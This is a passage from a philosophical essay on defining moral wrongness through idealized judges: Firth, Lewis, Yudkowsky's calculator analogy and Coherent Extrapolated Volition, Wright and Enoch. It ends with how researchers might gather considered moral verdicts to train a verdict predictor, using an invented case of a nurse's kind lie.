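Unlike Rawls, who described people one might meet, Firth (1952) described a hypothetical *ideal observer* in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. On his theory, to call an act wrong is to say that any such observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. He is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and otherwise a normal human being.

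Firth took care to keep moral words out of this description. The observer's knowledge can't include which acts are wrong, or the definition would be circular. Being disinterested means having no desires about particular individuals as such, so the observer might want dying patients to have calm nights but not want this specially for his own father. His reaction has to be an experience we could identify without using the word "wrong", so it can't be the belief that the act is wrong.

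The two wordings of the nurse's story would not affect this observer, because he would know everything about her act without reading a description. But researchers can't ask him what he thinks. Richard Brandt soon objected that two ideal observers might react differently. If one disapproved of every lie and the other only of unkind ones, not every ideal observer would disapprove of the nurse's lie, so on Firth's definition it would not be wrong.

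Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defined value rather than wrongness. He held that our values are whatever we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, and conditions are ideal when we imagine it as fully as possible. To find out whether a calm night that depends on a lie is worth having, a person should imagine as fully as she can what it would be like to live through that night and through the alternative.

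This definition contains no moral words, and it rules out mistakes under ideal conditions. If all of us would value a calm night of that kind when fully acquainted with it, then it is a value for us. But "we" may include only the speaker and people like her, so another population could have different values. Lewis also considered that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. He conceded that perhaps nothing perfectly deserves the name "value", but thought that what his definition picks out deserves it well enough.

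### A calculator that can malfunction

In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about how to make powerful AI systems safe, imagines entering "2 + 3" into two calculators. The first works out what 2 plus 3 is. The second works out what it will display, so whatever it displays is correct. Only the first can malfunction, and Yudkowsky thinks that people making moral judgments are like it.

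The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary. He holds that "right" refers to a fixed question about how to keep people from harm, how to have more fun, and many other things. Nobody can state the question completely, but deciding to do something doesn't make it the answer.

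On the simple dispositional theory, Smith is the second kind of calculator, since any answer he regularly gives counts as correct. A verdict predictor can perfectly predict other people's answers even if those answers are wrong.

In *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what makes an answer a malfunction. A calculator multiplying 19 by 103 should display 1957, but a cosmic ray strikes it and it displays 1959. All its parts still obey the laws of physics. The answer is wrong only relative to the question we took the calculator to be answering. We can't treat any one of a hundred calculators, each with a 10% chance of error, as the standard, but together they give us very strong evidence about the correct answer.

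Yudkowsky gives the moral example of a man who sees a slave being whipped. It doesn't occur to him at first that slavery is wrong. Then he goes home, imagines himself in the slave's place, and concludes that it is. He has learned nothing new about the outside world, so his change of mind resembles finishing a calculation.

Commenters raised objections much like Kripke's. One asked what determines which idealized process a person's brain is carrying out, since the answer depends so much on how we idealize it. A person might be open to several kinds of correction, each leading him to a different conclusion that he would never give up, and it is unclear which conclusion would be his true morality. Another commenter supposed that 90% of the calculators showed 1967 for 103 × 19. We could still find the correct answer, 1957, by counting pebbles laid out in 103 rows of 19, but we have no similar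 way to check whether the nurse acted wrongly.

The comparison with calculators clarifies what a moral mistake would be, but not how to recognize one. Engineers know what a calculator is supposed to compute, but nobody has a similar specification for a person.

### What people would want if they knew more

Four years earlier, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) had proposed a goal for a future AI system powerful enough to shape the world. The system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then be guided by those wishes where they agree.

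In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, then, Fred wants box B. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. His real motive is hatred, which he sincerely believes is never a good reason to kill, and he would be horrified by his decision if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count killing Steve as part of what Fred really wants.

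The second example requires Fred to be closer to the person he wishes he were, which is different from requiring him to be good. In principle, we could find out what kind of person he wishes to be without making any moral judgment of our own. But the result might not be good, since a man who wished he were more ruthless would become more ruthless.

The condition about developing together is harder to keep free of moral assumptions. Yudkowsky wants it to include social influences "contributing to niceness", and somebody has to decide which influences those are. He hopes to leave such decisions to the people themselves, by improving their wishes in the way they would want. But a programmer has to supply the first procedure for finding out how they would want their wishes improved. Yudkowsky points out that calling a procedure an extrapolation of Fred's wishes doesn't make it one. The procedure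 could simulate a potted plant in Fred's place and interpret the movements of its leaves.

Yudkowsky uses the word *muddle* for wishes that contradict each other. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might count for less than a strong and clear one held by 10%. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic for the system to work out, it should stop or call a programmer rather than guess. People who condemn the nurse under one wording and excuse her under the other are muddled in roughly this sense, so here too the procedure might give no verdict on her.

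### Fair, calm, or whatever it takes

We can describe good judges or good conditions for judging in three ways:

| Description of the judge | Can we apply it without knowing which acts are wrong? | Does it guarantee right verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, calm and consistent | Yes | No |
| Fair and morally sensitive | No | Perhaps |
| Has whatever it takes to judge rightly | No | Yes, but trivially |

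Suppose we describe a competent moral judge as someone who knows every fact of a case, is perfectly calm, and never contradicts themselves. Two people could fit this description and still disagree about a nurse who told a kind lie, because one condemns all lies and the other condemns only unkind ones. If they mean the same thing by "wrong", one of them is mistaken about the nurse.

We might add that a good judge is fair, and so gives proper weight to the patient's interest in hearing the truth. But we would need to know a good deal about when lying is wrong to know what weight is proper. The last description, of a judge who has whatever it takes to judge correctly, avoids this problem only because it is trivial. It is just as trivial that a person who has whatever it takes to count the leaves on an oak correctly will count them correctly, and we learn nothing about leaves from it.

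Crispin Wright, in work from the late 1980s and early 1990s, set out requirements that explain what is wrong with each description. He considered statements such as "An act is wrong if and only if a suitable judge in suitable conditions would judge it wrong". He wanted to know when the best judgments *determine* what a concept applies to, and when they only detect it. For them to determine it, he thought, such a statement must meet four requirements:

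1. We can know that it is true just by thinking about the concepts involved.
2. It describes the suitable judge and conditions in some detail, without saying "whatever it takes".
3. Whether the judge and conditions are suitable doesn't depend on which acts are wrong.
4. Nothing else explains better why the best judgments match the facts.

Colour words come close to meeting these requirements, since we can describe daylight and ordinary eyesight without saying which things are green. Shape words don't, because to judge by sight that a box is square, a person has to look at it from several sides while its shape stays the same, and whether its shape stays the same is itself a fact about its shape.

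Wright argued that moral words fail the third requirement because a suitable judge needs a suitable moral outlook, and whether she has one is a moral question. If we instead require only that she be informed, calm and consistent, we can't know from the concepts alone that her verdicts will be right. Requiring her to have "whatever it takes" to judge correctly fails the second requirement. Boghossian's argument about misleading background beliefs leads to the same difficulty. A judge who is convinced that the dying have no claim to the truth may be informed and calm, and we can't exclude her for holding a misleading moral belief until we know that it is misleading.

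### Why check the battery?

Even a successful description would leave open why anyone should care more about the reactions of ideal judges than about those of actual people, which Enoch asks in *Why idealize?* (2005). We want a watch to have a good battery because we want it to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading on the watch *made* it three o'clock, any reading would be right, and a weak battery would be no reason to distrust it.

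Ideal conditions make sense in the same way if judges are trying to detect which acts are wrong. But as Jason Kawall explains, ideal observer theories hold that the observer's attitudes make acts right, not that the observer is good at noticing which acts are already right. A defender can't say that a well-informed observer is more likely to be right, because nothing is right until the observer reacts to it. She might say that idealizing gives more believable results than everybody's actual reactions do. Enoch thinks this is ad hoc, since it gives no reason within the theory for preferring one set of reactions to another.

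David Sobel replied that a theory based on people's own attitudes does have a reason to prefer informed ones. For example, Fred wanted box A because of a false belief about what was inside, so giving him box B respects what he wanted all along. We don't need to assume that diamonds are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. Sobel's reply seems right about information, but it is less clear why the theory should also require people to be dispassionate. Yudkowsky could say that Fred himself would disown his hatred, but a man who was proud of his hatred would not. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that, as the title indicates, the problem remains.

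A different reply appeals to colour. Even if things are green only because of how they look to people, we would still ignore what people say under a yellow lamp. So caring about good conditions doesn't prove that the truth is independent of our reactions. A defender of Enoch could ask why daylight counts as good. Perhaps the answer is only that people see most things in daylight and largely agree about them there. But well-informed, calm people go on disagreeing about lies, so this answer gives less support to ideal conditions for moral judgment.

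Researchers who study verdicts can avoid Enoch's challenge by agreeing that judges detect something. They can then say they prefer calm and informed respondents because such people are more likely to be right. But they need evidence that calmness helps. People know that weak batteries make watches run slow because they have compared watches with other clocks. For moral judgments, the evidence comes from other subjects, such as arithmetic, and from moral cases where we are already confident of the answer. Relying on this evidence is reasonable, but it is weakest for the disputed cases, where researchers most need it.

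### Circular explanations that still inform

David Wiggins and John McDowell, writing in the 1980s, denied that circularity is always a fault. For example, the claim that a joke is funny if and only if it merits amusement is circular, because we can't say which jokes merit amusement without saying which are funny. But the claim is still informative. It connects being funny with a human response, a connection nobody would make for being square, and it allows that a funny joke may get no laughs because the audience is tired. Similarly, we might say that an act is wrong if and only if it merits disapproval. On this view, we understand the act's wrongness and the disapproval together, and we can't explain either without relying on the other.

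This is a good account of how people explain moral concepts to each other. Parents teach a child what is wrong and what to be indignant about at the same time. But researchers can't use it to choose their data. If they kept only the verdicts of people whose disapproval was merited, they would have to decide who those people were, and a predictor trained on those verdicts would learn the researchers' own moral views.

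Rawls avoided circularity because he was concerned with evidence, not definitions. A circular explanation of "wrong" may help someone who already has some grasp of the concept. But if we choose judges because they agree with a principle, their agreement gives us no reason to accept that principle.

### Tests that assume no moral answer

Researchers can also look for mistakes without describing a good judge. If two verdicts on the same act conflict, and the people who gave them mean the same by "wrong", one of the verdicts is mistaken, whatever morality requires. Researchers can look for such conflicts between answers to equivalent wordings of a question, between one person's answers on different occasions, and between the answers of people who judge independently.

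In the nurse's case, comparing the wordings shows that at least 40% of people would change their verdict depending on which one they read. It also raises the minimum estimate of how often people are mistaken. If we looked at each wording separately, and either verdict could be right, we could conclude only that at least the minority was mistaken: 20% of people under the first wording and 40% under the second, or 30% on average. But both wordings describe the same act, so the same verdict must be right for both. The average error rate is therefore 40% if the lie was wrong and 60% if it wasn't.

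This test uses a moral premise, because calling the two wordings equivalent assumes that the order of the sentences doesn't matter morally. That assumption is safe and doesn't tell us whether lying to the dying is wrong. But if a third version gave the nurse a selfish motive and the patient still had the same calm night, people would disagree about whether it was equivalent to the other two, depending on whether they think motives matter or only results do.

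Asking the same person again reveals careless mistakes. If everyone has a settled opinion but ticks the wrong box 5% of the time, two answers from one person will conflict 9.5% of the time. Real respondents changed their answers about kidney patients a little more often than that. But if each person always reads the same wording, repetition won't reveal the wording's influence, because it affects their answers the same way each time. They may also remember and repeat their first answer.

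Comparing independent judges gives a more misleading result. Two randomly chosen people agree 68% of the time if both read about the lie first, and 52% of the time if both read about the motive first. Because 52% is barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses, researchers might decide to trust only the verdicts on the lie-first wording. That would be a good decision if the lie was wrong, but if it wasn't, they would have kept the wording that misled 80% of people and discarded the one that misled 40%.

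People who all consistently make the same mistake pass all three tests, because each test compares verdicts only with other verdicts. As the swap between the concept and the mistakes implies, the results would be the same whether the people who passed were always right or always wrong.

The choice of judges can hide such a mistake. Researchers who asked only free citizens in a slaveholding town might have found that most of them thought slavery permissible, no matter how the question was worded or when it was asked. Many enslaved people would have disagreed. Under Rawls's rule against choosing judges by race or class, the researchers would have asked them too and found the disagreement, although that alone would not have shown who was right.

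### Training on considered verdicts

Most verdict data consists of quick answers. Researchers could instead collect something closer to considered judgments by checking that respondents have understood the facts, presenting the best arguments on each side, showing them both wordings, and asking them again a week later. A predictor trained on these answers would learn what people say after reflection. It would copy fewer slips and misreadings, and people who had compared the two wordings would probably be less affected by the order of the sentences.

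To continue the invented example, suppose that 70% of people who go through this process call the nurse's lie wrong under both wordings. The predictor's majority answer is now consistent. If the lie was wrong, the average error rate has fallen from 40% to 30%, and if it wasn't, the rate has risen from 60% to 70%. Reflection has removed the contradiction in either case, but it has made people more accurate only if the lie was wrong.

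A short pause for thought is unlikely to be enough. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, telling people to reflect did not reduce the effect of case order on their judgments. Rawls's conditions are much more demanding, so verdicts that meet them are expensive to collect. Researchers might get a few thousand considered verdicts for the cost of a million quick ones, so they might train a predictor on the quick verdicts and then use the considered ones to correct it.

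Recording how people revise their verdicts might help most. Rawls noticed that competent people often blame others for character traits those others could not have changed. They also accept a rule that nobody should be condemned for something his choices could not have changed. When someone points out the conflict, they often keep the rule and take back the blame.

Comparing verdicts with principles can uncover a mistake that people make however the question is worded. Suppose 90% of people consistently approve of lying to dying patients, but most of them also believe adult patients should decide for themselves what to be told. If they were shown the conflict, some would stop approving of the lie, and others would make an exception to the principle for dying patients. Their choices would be further but inconclusive evidence about their moral concept, because people may alter a good principle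 to protect a prejudice.

When people gave up a considered judgment, Rawls therefore hoped to find what had led them to it, such as a false factual belief or a narrow bias. For example, those who approved of the lie might have assumed that dying patients would rather not hear bad news about their families. Researchers could check that assumption by asking patients, without first deciding whether the nurse did wrong.
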